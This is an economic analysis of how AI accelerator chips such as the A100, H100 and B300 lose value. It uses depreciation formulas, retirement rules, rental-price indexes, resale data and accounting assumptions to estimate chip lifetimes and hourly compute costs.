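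Blackwell's lead over Hopper also depends on the workload. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 did 12 times as much agentic work per dollar as the H100 on the Qwen3.5 model, partly because of 4-bit arithmetic. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on cost when there were few simultaneous users, and fell behind only under heavier loads, when it ran short of memory.

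These results imply very different rates of value loss. If H100s were valued only on the Qwen3.5 workload, they would be worth about 8% as much as the same spending on B300s, which arrived roughly three years later, a loss of 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. An H200 that handled only light traffic on DeepSeek V4 Pro would have lost very little value relative to the B200.

A broader measure shows smaller gains than the largest test results. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

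The right measure depends on what the estimate is for. Peak 8-bit speed is a reasonable way to count the world's computing power, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. For valuing chips that serve a particular model, tests of that model are a better measure. For a chip that does both training and inference, a sensible central rate is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, with a range from 0.10 to 0.30. The chip would then keep 30% of its value after three years, with a plausible range of 13% to 50%. The range of rates is a judgement, and the upper end is more likely than the lower for chips that run large models for agents.

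## Calculating a chip's value and retirement date

With estimates of how often chips fail and how quickly newer ones improve, an owner can calculate what a chip is worth and when to retire it. The owner has to calculate both together, because a chip that will run longer is worth more.

The economic theory behind this calculation is a century old. Accountants used to choose a depreciation formula more or less arbitrarily, then add the result to a machine's operating costs to find the cost of its product. *A General Mathematical Theory of Depreciation* (Hotelling, 1925, reprinted 1990) showed that depreciation and the cost of the product depend on each other, and that calculating them separately can give very different results from calculating them together. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits the paper with setting the standard for all later work on the subject.

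### The value formula

A chip is worth the rent it will bring in from now on, minus the cost of running it, plus whatever the owner can sell it for at the end. The owner has to discount later income, and also allow for the chance that the chip fails before earning it. At age a, the value is

V(a) = ∫ [R(t) − c] × exp(−(r + δ)(t − a)) dt + X × exp(−(r + δ)(T − a))

The integral adds up income from age a until the retirement age T. R(t) is the hourly rent at age t, averaged over all hours, including unrented ones. For owners who use their own chips, R(t) is what they would otherwise pay to rent the same computing power. The running cost per hour is c, the discount rate is r, the failure rate is δ, and X is the sale value at retirement.

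Suppose a chip will rent for $0.76 an hour three years from now and cost $0.37 an hour to run. It will then earn $0.39 an hour after running costs, but with a 10% annual discount rate and a 5% annual failure rate, that $0.39 is worth about $0.25 today.

### The retirement rule

If nobody will pay much for the used chip, its owner should run it for as long as an hour's rent covers an hour's running cost. Suppose the rent starts at R and falls at a constant rate g. After T years it is R × exp(−gT). Setting this equal to c and taking logarithms gives

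T = ln(R/c)/g

Here is the rule with illustrative inputs of $2.00 for R and $0.37 for c:

- If rents fall 28% a year, g is 0.32 and the chip retires after 5.2 years.
- If rents halve each year, g is 0.69 and the chip retires after 2.4 years.

The 28% comes from the older estimate of hardware progress in the previous section, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Putting 0.28 directly into the formula would incorrectly give 6.0 years, because g is a continuous rate.

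Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002) used the same condition to explain why firms retire computers that still work. He built on Robert Solow's 1959 model of "vintage capital", in which each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. In that model a firm never retires a working machine, because the machine's income shrinks but never reaches zero. Whelan added a support cost, so the firm retires the machine once its income no longer covers that cost.

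A chip's resale value brings its retirement date forward slightly, because an owner who keeps the chip gives up the interest on that money. If the owner could always sell the chip for $1,000, they would retire it less than two months before the 5.2-year mark.

The result depends much more on which costs belong in c. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running, including $0.05 for electricity. Nearly all the rest is colocation, the fee for space, power capacity and cooling in someone else's data centre. Owners should include this fee in c if they can stop paying it when they retire the chip, but those with their own building and no other use for the space have already spent the money. If c includes only the $0.05 for electricity, the example chip would run for 11.4 years instead of 5.2, though adding the cost of repairs and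 staff would shorten that.

### Value at each age

This table applies the value formula to the example chip, assuming a 10% discount rate, a 5% failure rate and no resale value at retirement.

| Age in years | Rent, falling 28% a year | Value | Rent, halving each year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $22,200 | $2.00 | $11,500 |
| 1 | $1.45 | $13,100 | $1.00 | $3,100 |
| 2 | $1.05 | $6,900 | $0.50 | $230 |
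| 3 | $0.76 | $3,000 | retired | – |
| 4 | $0.55 | $860 | – | – |
| 5 | $0.40 | $30 | – | – |

The chip's value falls faster than its rent because running costs take up a growing share of the rent and fewer years remain before the chip is retired. With rents falling 28% a year, the chip earns 38% of its original rent after three years but has 14% of its original value. The formula Cottier and colleagues used leaves out running costs, so it would give 38% for both.

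The loss also speeds up, from 41% of the value in the first year to 72% in the fourth. Whelan found this pattern in the prices of mainframes and terminals, which his model fitted best when he assumed no physical decay. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found the same pattern in second-hand prices for the V100 and A100. By March 2026, a V100 cost $60, which was 99.4% below its launch price.

Personal computers offer another comparison. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, found that a used PC sold for a third of its original price after two years, with negligible loss from ageing itself. Doms, Dunn and colleagues, in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, found that PCs lose about half their remaining value each year. That is much closer to the 28% column, where the chip keeps 31% of its value after two years, than to the column where rents halve each year and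 the chip loses 73% of its value in the first year. An analyst who sees resale prices halving every year therefore shouldn't conclude that rents are halving too.

Real rents don't fall this smoothly. Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. He uses actual spot rents and assumes customers used the chip 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it will earn about $12,000 a year for the next three. The six-year total is roughly $101,000, or about $78,000 after discounting at 10%. The owner would have recovered the purchase price in about a year and a half, but someone who bought the same chip later would have missed the most profitable year.

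### When power is scarce

In the calculation so far, an old chip stays in use as long as it covers its own costs. Where power is limited, it also has to earn more from that power than a replacement would. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost.

Preinreich (1940), in *The Economic Life of Industrial Equipment*, solved the equivalent problem for factories. In his example, a machine that nobody will replace should run for 14.7 years. If the factory can run only one machine at a time and will always buy another, each machine should run for only 7.6 years, because keeping the old one delays the profit, net of purchase price, from the next.

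For chips, the owner should keep the old one as long as

(R₁ − c₁)/k₁ > (R₂ − c₂ − P₂)/k₂

where 1 is the old chip, 2 is the replacement, k is the power each draws in kilowatts, and P₂ is the replacement's purchase cost per hour of its life.

Suppose the old chip draws 1.45 kW and rents for $2.00 an hour today. The replacement draws 2.09 kW and does 2.53 times as much work, like the H100 and GB200 in the previous section, so it rents for $5.06. It costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and will run for five years. Its rent also falls 28% a year, so it averages $2.76 over the five years, with early income weighted more heavily because of interest and failures.

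| Per hour | Old chip | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.00 | $2.76 |
| Running cost | $0.37 | $0.53 |
| Purchase cost | – | $1.62 |
| Income left | $1.63 | $0.60 |
| Income left per kilowatt | $1.12 | $0.29 |
| The same, ignoring purchase cost | $1.12 | $1.07 |

The old chip earns almost four times as much per kilowatt as the replacement would. If future replacements cost and earn the same as this one, the owner should switch when the old chip's rent falls to $0.79, which takes 2.9 years. The power limit therefore shortens the chip's life by 2.3 years. An owner who ignored the purchase cost would scrap the chip when its rent fell to $1.92, in less than two months.

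The price of new chips therefore affects how long owners keep old ones. If a new chip costs $30,000, the owner should replace the old one after 1.5 years. At about $68,600, the new chip would earn just enough to cover its costs, so the owner would keep the old one for the full 5.2 years even though power is scarce. A seller as dominant as Nvidia may be able to charge close to that, since buyers will pay more as long as the new chip is still worthwhile.

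### Do old chips become uneconomic?

In a Princeton CITP post, Mihir Kshirsagar compares old and new chips by revenue per kilowatt and argues that the old chip is no longer worth running once the gap is large enough. He cites an index that rates Blackwell as roughly 25 times more efficient, and concludes that running H100s in power-limited data centres will become untenable "at any rental price".

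He is right that there is a threshold, but his comparison leaves out the cost of the new chips. In the example above, replacing the old chip immediately would be worthwhile only if the new one brought in at least 2.9 times as much rent per kilowatt. At the late-2026 rents quoted earlier, $2.74 an hour for an H100 and $7.19 for a B300, the B300 brings in about 1.7 times as much per kilowatt, using the GB300's power draw for the B300.

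At those rents and an asking price of $68,035 per GPU for a B300 server, the full comparison leaves $1.63 per kilowatt-hour for the H100 and $0.52 for the B300. The B300 figure could be too high because the server price doesn't cover all the networking, or too low if B300 rents fall more slowly than 28% a year. But the gap is wide enough that an owner with working H100s had little reason to scrap them.

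The argument may still fail with larger efficiency gains. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that the GB300 does up to 25 times as much work per watt as Hopper on one model, and up to 10 times as much on another. If a tenfold gain meant ten times the rent per kilowatt, the $50,000 chip in the example would earn back its price in about 11 weeks. Competition among buyers would then raise the price of such chips or lower the rent for their work. Customers also rent H100s for jobs on which Blackwell's advantage is much smaller.

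Kshirsagar also argues that, even without a power limit, a chip has almost no value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work is worth. This is the simple retirement rule, and it is correct. He took the A100's rent of $1.35 an hour as a sign of this, but by Zeoli's estimate of running costs, that rent was still more than three times what an A100 cost to run.

His argument would be much stronger if new chips became plentiful and cheap while power stayed scarce. Scientific computing offers some precedent. In ITPro's *The long goodnight*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, recalls that about ten years ago centres replaced their machines roughly every three years because the space and other resources were better used for new ones.

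Owners can also get more work out of limited power by lowering the clock speeds of GPUs they already have. *Wattlytics* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing the costs of computing clusters, found that moderately lower speeds saved substantial energy with little loss of performance. When GPUs were slowed too far, the lost work outweighed the energy savings.

### Buildings that can't take new racks

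Replacing old chips also requires a building that can power and cool the new ones, and Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains why the existing building often can't. A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kW and uses air cooling, and older data halls supply roughly 20 kW per rack, enough for three such servers. A GB200 or GB300 rack draws 120 to 140 kW and needs liquid cooling piped directly to its chips, so an owner would have to rebuild the hall's power and cooling before installing one.

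In the model, the cost of rebuilding the hall is part of the replacement's purchase cost. If that cost eliminates the replacement's profit, the power in the hall has no better use and the old chip retires under the simple rule. Tom's Hardware gives this as one reason CoreWeave could sign a contract to rent out A100s into 2029.

An older data hall may still be able to house some Blackwell chips. Before the launch, SemiAnalysis reported that a 700-watt version, the B100, could fit into existing H100 servers with almost no changes, and that the 1,000-watt B200 could still use air cooling in a redesigned server. Eight B200s would draw 8 kW before counting the rest of the server, so one server could plausibly fit in a 20 kW rack. But those chips wouldn't have the 72-GPU connections behind much of Blackwell's advantage in inference tests. The owner of an older hall must therefore choose between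 a costly rebuild and a smaller improvement.

This protects old chips only while they stay in old data halls. In a new liquid-cooled building, an H100 uses power that could go to the newest racks, and someone planning a new site has no reason to fill it with A100s.

### Moving old chips to less demanding work

The retirement rule assumes a single rent that falls steadily, but an owner can move a chip from one job to another. The chip's rent at any moment is then the most it could earn in any suitable job, and the owner should move it when another job starts paying more.

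Suppose fast inference pays $2.00 an hour when the chip is new, and that rent halves each year. Batch work (large jobs with no urgent deadline) pays $0.80 an hour at first, and that rent falls 15% a year. The owner moves the chip to batch work after 1.7 years, when both pay $0.60 an hour, and retires it after 4.7 years. Without batch work, the chip would retire after 2.4 years.

The second job nearly doubles the chip's working life but raises its value when new by only 12%, from $11,500 to $12,900, because the extra income is small and comes late. The claims that old chips are still in use and that they have lost most of their value can therefore both be true.

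MBI Deep Dives quotes an argument for giving batch work to old chips, because an owner can keep an A100 fully busy with large batches, while an expensive B200 doing the same work might sit partly idle. Some customers also need features that newer chips have cut back. According to ServerNews' *AWS*, a Russian trade-press report from February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. He gave high demand as the main reason, but added that some customers can't move to Blackwell because their calculations need higher numerical precision. ServerNews suspects he also wanted to reassure investors.

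At the bottom of the market, *DumpsterCluster* used second-hand GPUs costing $60 each to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. At that price, the original owner recovers little of the chip's cost.

Whether a chip moves to other work depends on how much that work pays. If batch work started at $0.50 an hour in the example, its rent would fall below running costs before the fast-inference rent did, and the chip would retire after 2.4 years, just as it would without batch work. A glut of old chips could have this effect. Kshirsagar compares it to the used-car market after Tesla cut its new-car prices, when used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.

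Cloud companies have kept chips for longer than the 5.2 years in the main example. According to MBI Deep Dives, Microsoft's Azure scheduled its K80, P100 and P40 machines for retirement in 2023, seven to nine years after those chips launched. Zeoli adds that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, and that none of the chips he lists were retired because they had stopped working. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the newest version of CUDA, its programming software, when the V100 was eight years old. An owner who keeps such a chip has to maintain older software, which adds to the cost of running the chip.

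With the same starting rent and running cost as before, an eight-year life would imply that rents fell about 19% a year. Zeoli calculates a similar 18% a year for the A100, but he compares Amazon's launch price with later market rents, which may exaggerate the fall. The cloud retirement dates could understate how fast rents fell, because they show when the last machines left service, and most of the fleet may have been retired earlier.

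### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time, starting from the chip that rents for $2.00, costs $0.37 to run and loses 28% of its rent each year. That chip retires after 5.2 years and is worth $22,200 when new.

| Input | Range tried | Retirement age in years | Value when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fall in rent | 50% to 18% | 2.4 to 8.5 | $11,500 to $32,100 |
| Starting rent | $1.00 to $4.00 | 3.1 to 7.4 | $6,200 to $57,400 |
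| Running cost | $0.74 to $0.185 | 3.1 to 7.4 | $12,400 to $28,700 |
| Replacement's price when power is scarce | $30,000 to $68,600 | 1.5 to 5.2 | $4,200 to $22,200 |
| Discount rate | 20% to 5% | 5.2 | $19,600 to $23,700 |
| Failure rate | 9% to 2% | 5.2 | $21,100 to $23,100 |

In the scarce-power row, the old chip's value is what remains after subtracting the profit a replacement could have made with the same electricity.

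The annual fall in rent affects the retirement date most, and the starting rent affects the chip's value most. Doubling the starting rent extends the chip's life by as much as halving the running cost does, because the retirement rule uses only the ratio of the two. But doubling the starting rent adds far more to the chip's value.

The failure rate doesn't affect when a working chip should retire, because that depends only on whether the next hour's rent will cover the cost of running it. It has little effect on the chip's value either. Zeoli reports that Delta, an American academic cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, replaced six cards during the periods he covers, which implies a failure rate below 1% a year. Using 1% instead of 5% would raise the example chip's value by about 5%. Even *GATE*'s 30% would leave the chip worth $16,600, which is more than it would be worth if rents halved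 every year.

The discount rate affects the retirement date when power is scarce, because a lower rate makes buying a replacement more attractive. With a $50,000 replacement, an operator would retire the old chip after 2.6 years at a 5% discount rate and after 3.5 years at 20%. Similarly, *The Business Cycle, Financial Performance, and the Retirement of Capital Goods* found that firms are much more likely to retire other kinds of equipment when the cost of capital is low. They also retire more equipment during recessions, when its output tends to earn less.

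## Testing the model against rental and resale prices

The 28% annual fall in rent used so far comes from how fast new chips improve, so it needs checking against the prices customers paid. The H100 is the best chip for this because its rental records go back to the 2023 shortage.

Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* puts cloud rents for the H100 at $7 to $10 an hour at launch and $2 to $4 by late 2025. Customers who signed up for a year paid much less from the start. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index averages prices across the cloud market, and the last column gives the price range for the middle half of one-year contracts.

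| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
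| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint for one-year contracts fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or 21% a year. The composite index fell about 35% a year from late 2023. The model's predicted decline of 28% a year lies between the two, so in October 2025 it would have looked like a good forecast. At that rate, contract rents would have fallen another 15% over the next six months, but they rose 41%, to $2.40.

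SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation, which use huge numbers of tokens. Supply also tightened, as memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI developers renewed their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. The model assumes that a customer who finds an H100 too expensive can rent a newer chip that does the same work for less. In early 2026 few customers could, because others had already booked all the capacity due before August or September.

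Rents rose further after April. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites index data from Silicon Data showing that the H100's hourly rent rose from just under $2 in January to close to $3 by August. Asianet Newsable reports that Ornn's H100 price was 35% higher in late October than in January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* puts that rise at 54%, and lists rises of 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100. However, Asianet Newsable gives 9% to 143% as the range by which rents exceeded a six-year straight-line decline, so the second Russian article may have confused the two measures.

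### How the indexes work

Some customers rent chips on demand, paying by the hour and stopping when they like, or rent spare capacity at the current spot price. Others sign contracts for months or years and often pay about 25% in advance. Providers charge contract customers less per hour because the contracted chips won't sit idle. Most rental spending goes through contracts, according to SemiAnalysis.

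Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the machines sell out before prices rise. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, yet the composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March and did not reflect a 38% rise in contract rents. Failed bids can also go unrecorded. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU H100 server, well above the highest index price of 87,000, and found no supply.

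SemiAnalysis calculates the composite index every hour. It takes at most one price from each provider, rejects implausible jumps, and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. The weights matter because hyperscalers charge more. IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog, cites median on-demand H100 prices of $7.89 at hyperscalers and $4.17 at specialist GPU clouds. An index of these prices would be $6.03 if hyperscalers had half the weight and $5.10 if they had a quarter. A price change by one large seller can also move such an index. Amazon reportedly cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, and the composite index for July was 16% below its second-quarter level.

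SemiAnalysis gets contract prices by surveying more than 100 providers and customers each month and checking their answers against actual deals, including a few it arranged itself. The survey captures negotiated prices that never appear online, but outsiders have to trust it.

Spot prices can change quickly. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. An annual rate of value loss calculated from spot prices therefore depends heavily on the week the year starts.

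### Evidence that old chips keep earning

CoreWeave is the most quoted example. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in November 2025 that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, a new customer immediately rented them at 95% of the original price. In August 2026 he announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

The H100 deal looks unusually good. In November 2025, the midpoint price for one-year contracts was 42% lower than in the second half of 2023. If the expired contract dated from that earlier period, CoreWeave did far better than the market, perhaps because the original price was low or because the new customer needed chips urgently. One batch also can't represent CoreWeave's whole fleet. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the company's finance chief, only a very limited share of its capacity is coming up for renewal. By March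 2026, though, SemiAnalysis was hearing of other H100 contracts renewed at their original rates from two or three years earlier.

The A100 contract is strong evidence against a three-year life, but it is consistent with a fairly pessimistic forecast of rents. Under the retirement rule, an A100 that rents for $1.40 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run would stay in service for another 3.9 years even if its rent fell 28% a year from now on. The nine years also run from the A100's launch, and many of CoreWeave's cards may be newer.

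In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was still scarce, according to an essay by Feeley that quotes the episode. Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta owns its data centres, so he probably meant that an H100 could earn more, not that it would sell for more. H100 rents were indeed higher than a year earlier.

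The price of a long contract also reflects how fast the two sides expect rents to fall. If both expected a fall of 28% a year, a five-year contract should cost about 40% less per month than a one-year contract. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month per server for five years, only 3% less than the 87,000 yuan asked for a one-year lease elsewhere in China. No customer had signed the five-year contract yet, so the quote may only reflect what the seller hoped to get.

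Most of the people who make these claims profit if others believe them. CoreWeave needs lenders and shareholders to accept that its chips will last. Nvidia sells the chips, and its finance chief says that six-year-old A100s are still fully used. Meta has spent heavily on Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps AI companies find GPUs. The investor Michael Burry, who argues that hyperscalers write off their chips too slowly, has bet against Nvidia's shares. A signed contract is better evidence than their opinions, but companies choose which contracts to announce.

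### Resale prices in *DumpsterCluster*

Second-hand prices give a much bleaker picture. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the *DumpsterCluster* machine from used parts, collected eBay listings for two older chips and fitted a curve called a stretched exponential:

P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, and τ sets the time scale. The curve has the same shape as the Weibull survival curve used to model failures, so when β is above 1, the price falls by a larger percentage each month than it did the month before.

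| | V100, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| τ, in months | 48.3 | 61.7 |
| β | 2.43 | 4.66 |
| Price in March 2026 | $60 | $1,900 |

The curves fit the listings almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the model. Each curve starts from the price of a new chip and has no observations for the next three or four years, so the fit can't show whether prices followed the curve in between. The V100 curve gives about $715 for May 2024, but Cao and colleagues bought V100s that month for $215 each.

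The A100 curve also implies an extreme fall in price, to about $855 in September 2026 and $600 in November, when the price would be less than a third of what it was eight months earlier. Laurent cited prices of $2,000 to $4,000 in September, which don't suggest such a collapse, though they come from a Reddit comment that may be older. The recorded prices are useful evidence, but the curve is a poor guide to future prices.

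Physical wear didn't cause the collapse in prices. Cao and colleagues tested their used V100s before installing them, and only one of the 128 failed in a year of operation.

### Why A100 prices differ so much

The A100's second-hand price ranges from under $2,000 to almost $19,000, depending on what the seller is offering.

| What the seller offers | Asking price per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s on a baseboard, no server | $1,800 | Philpot |
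| 40 GB A100 on eBay | $1,900 | Cao and colleagues |
| Used 40 GB A100 | $2,000–4,000 | Laurent |
| Used 80 GB A100 | $5,800 | Cao and colleagues |
| Refurbished 40 GB A100 | $7,800 | Philpot |
| 80 GB A100 as a plug-in card | $18,900 | Philpot |

Memory explains part of the price range. Refurbished chips also cost more because the seller has tested them and may offer a warranty. Philpot puts that premium at 15 to 25 percentage points for H100s, far too little to explain a price four times as high. The chip's physical form probably matters more. Plug-in cards fit ordinary servers, but many data-centre GPUs are modules that work only on a special baseboard. The baseboard in the table cost about $14,500 with all eight chips, or about $1,800 per chip. That is close to the eBay price of $1,900, so the A100s sold there may well have been modules too.

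A buyer of loose modules also needs a server, processors, memory and network equipment. In *DumpsterCluster*, the 128 GPUs account for only $7,680 of a total cost of about $22,000. When server memory becomes more expensive, as it did in early 2026, a complete machine costs more to build, so buyers will pay less for the modules. The same memory shortage raised rents by delaying new data centres, so it could move rents and module prices in opposite directions.

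An installed A100 has power, cooling and often a paying customer. At the December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, with a running cost of $0.40 an hour and rents falling 28% a year, the value formula gives about $10,700 if the chip is always rented and $4,900 if it is rented 70% of the time. Those values include the chip's share of the server and network. Few owners would take a working chip out of service to sell the module for $1,900, so the loose modules for sale come mostly from owners who were closing or refitting a data hall. If many of these owners sell at once, a small group of buyers has to absorb all the chips. Cao and colleagues blame excess supply for the fall in the V100's price from $215 to about $60 in two years.

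The timing of the price data also matters. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, spot rents for most chips fell in the first quarter of 2026 and started to recover only in April and May, after Cao and colleagues had recorded their prices. By October, 32-gigabyte V100s were selling at a premium of about $200, more than three times the March price of a 16-gigabyte V100.

Prices for complete servers fit the model much better. Philpot reports that used H100 servers sold for $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per GPU. The model in the previous section valued a chip that rents for $2.00 an hour at $22,200, and H100 contracts were close to that rent at the time. Buyers' expectations were apparently about as pessimistic as the model's assumptions, and anyone who bought at those prices got a bargain.

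Later prices in China were much higher. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, which is 40 months of rent at the highest rate. The model's example chip is worth only 15 months of rent. To justify 40 months, a buyer would need to expect rents to fall only about 7% a year, or 14% if running costs were negligible. One quote is weak evidence, but H200 servers also cost about 40 months of rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* reported that the sale price of H200 servers rose three times in a month, to 5.45 million yuan, while customers raised their rental budgets. Export controls make replacements hard to get in China, so these prices may not apply elsewhere.

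### Separating age, generation and date

Even a perfect record of H100 prices couldn't show how fast H100s lose value with age. An H100's age since launch and the calendar date always increase together, so we can't separate the effect of age on its price from the effect of changing market conditions.

H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to Ornn. If ten months of ageing and obsolescence cut an H100's rent by 10%, the general shortage must have raised rents by 50%. If they cut it by 28%, the shortage must have raised rents by 88%. Both explanations fit the H100's rental record equally well.

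Comparing several chips on the same date controls for the general shortage's effect on prices, but it introduces differences between generations. An A100 might rent for less than a B200 because it is older, because it was always slower, or because customers currently want more memory.

The available indexes differ on whether the H100's rent rose or fell relative to the B200's. In Ornn's data, B200 rents rose 120% between January and October, so the H100's rent fell about 39% relative to the B200's, even though it rose in absolute terms. In Silicon Data's figures, the B200's rent rose only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, so the H100's rent gained roughly a third relative to it. The indexes cover different periods and types of rental, but anyone who used only one could reach a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about obsolescence.

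Physical ageing is easier to isolate, because Nvidia made A100s for several years. An A100 from 2020 and one from 2023 belong to the same generation, so any difference in their rent on the same day would come from wear or remaining warranty. Cloud customers usually rent an A100 without choosing its year of manufacture, which suggests that wear has little effect on the rent of a chip that still works.

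### How economists handled personal computers

Economists faced the same problem with personal computers. Doms and colleagues give an example in which a new PC costs $1,000 every year and a one-year-old PC sells for $550, so the owner loses 45% in the first year. If progress also makes any given level of PC quality 25% cheaper each year, roughly 25 points of that loss come from the general price decline, which they call revaluation, and the other 20 come from the PC's age.

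To make this split with real data, they collected 12,896 prices of used PCs from dealers' price guides for 1985 to 2002. They used a regression to estimate how a PC's price depended on its processor speed, memory, disk size, age and date of sale. Describing each PC by its measurable features, rather than giving each generation its own effect, let them compare similar PCs of different ages on the same date. As with the A100's nine years, age meant time since the model's launch, not the age of the individual machine.

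The researchers could then split a PC's yearly loss of about half its value between progress in new PCs and ageing. By their own estimate, the price of a given level of quality fell about 33% a year, and ageing took an average of 22% a year over the first five years. When they used the official price index for new PCs, which fell more slowly, the estimated ageing rate rose to 34%. The total loss was well established, but the split depended on how they measured progress in new PCs.

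"Ageing" here mostly means obsolescence rather than wear. Doms and colleagues think old PCs lost value because they couldn't run new software or lacked features that had become standard. That would explain why Geske and colleagues, who counted obsolescence separately, found almost no loss from ageing itself. To check whether used prices were low because sellers were getting rid of faulty machines, Doms and colleagues repeated the analysis with the wholesale prices that dealers paid for PCs in excellent condition, and got nearly the same result. The same check would be useful for eBay prices of A100s.

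The same method would be harder to apply to AI chips. The PC data, which Byrne, Dunn and Pinto later extended to 2014, cover nearly 30 years of prices for many models, but the A100 has been on sale for only six years, and few other designs matter much in the rental market. Quality is also harder to measure because a GB200's lead over an H100 varies so much from test to test.

### What 2026 rules out, and how to recognise a glut

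The rise in rents shows that a chip doesn't always earn less each year once its successor is on sale. It also makes a three-year economic life very hard to defend for the A100 or H100. But rents may still be falling over the long run. Even in April 2026, one-year H100 contracts cost 21% less than in the first half of 2023, a fall of about 8% a year. Rents also don't measure failure rates, because customers pay only for chips that work.

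A forecaster should therefore assume the shortage can end. A temporary shortage can nearly double a chip's value even if the long-run rate of obsolescence stays the same. If the rent on the $2.00 chip stays flat for two years and then falls 28% a year, the chip runs for 7.2 years instead of 5.2, and its value when new rises from $22,200 to about $41,100.

A glut would probably show up first as on-demand machines sitting idle, because providers are slow to change their prices. List prices would then fall, customers would renew contracts at lower rates, and five-year contracts would become much cheaper per month than one-year contracts. The resale price of a complete server would also equal fewer months of rent. Low prices for V100s sold without a server wouldn't be enough to prove a glut, since they were already cheap when H100s sold out.

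The model can also estimate how far rents could fall. In the previous section's example, a new chip that does the work of 2.53 H100s costs $2.15 an hour to buy and run. If competition pushed its average rent down to that cost, an H100 doing the same kind of work would earn about $0.85 an hour. That is still more than twice its running cost, so most owners with enough power would keep their H100s running. An A100, which is about a third as fast, would earn $0.27 an hour, less than the $0.40 it costs to run, so owners would retire many A100s.

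## How accounting and lending assumptions set the cost of compute

A company pays for a chip years before anyone knows how long the chip will earn money, so the company and any lender have to assume a useful life for it. That assumption determines how much each hour of computing has to earn, how much profit the company reports, and how much it can borrow.

### The hourly cost of a $40,000 system

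Zeoli put the price of an H100, with its share of the server and network, at $40,000. If the owner wants to recover that price with interest in equal yearly amounts, each amount is

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where P is the purchase price, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 10% interest over six years, A is $9,184. A system that customers use 80% of the time works 7,008 hours a year, so each of those hours has to bring in $1.31. Over three years, A is $16,085, or $2.30 an hour. Neither figure includes power or other running costs, and both assume that the system is worth nothing at the end.

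The table shows the cost per hour of use at other interest rates, and with a sale after three years.

| Interest rate | Six years | Three years | Three years, then sold for $12,000 | Three years, then sold for $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.12 | $2.10 | $1.55 | $1.19 |
| 10% | $1.31 | $2.30 | $1.78 | $1.43 |
| 15% | $1.51 | $2.50 | $2.01 | $1.68 |

With no resale value, a three-year life costs just under a dollar more than a six-year life at all three interest rates. But raising the interest rate from 5% to 15% increases the six-year cost by 34% and the three-year cost by only 19%, because the six-year owner owes money for longer. Buyers who expect their chips to last longer therefore depend more on low interest rates.

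Resale value narrows the gap much more than interest rates do. At 10% interest, selling the system for $12,000 after three years closes about half the gap. That is 30% of the original price, in line with the earlier central estimate of hardware progress. To close the gap completely, the system would have to sell for about $22,800, or 57% of its original price.

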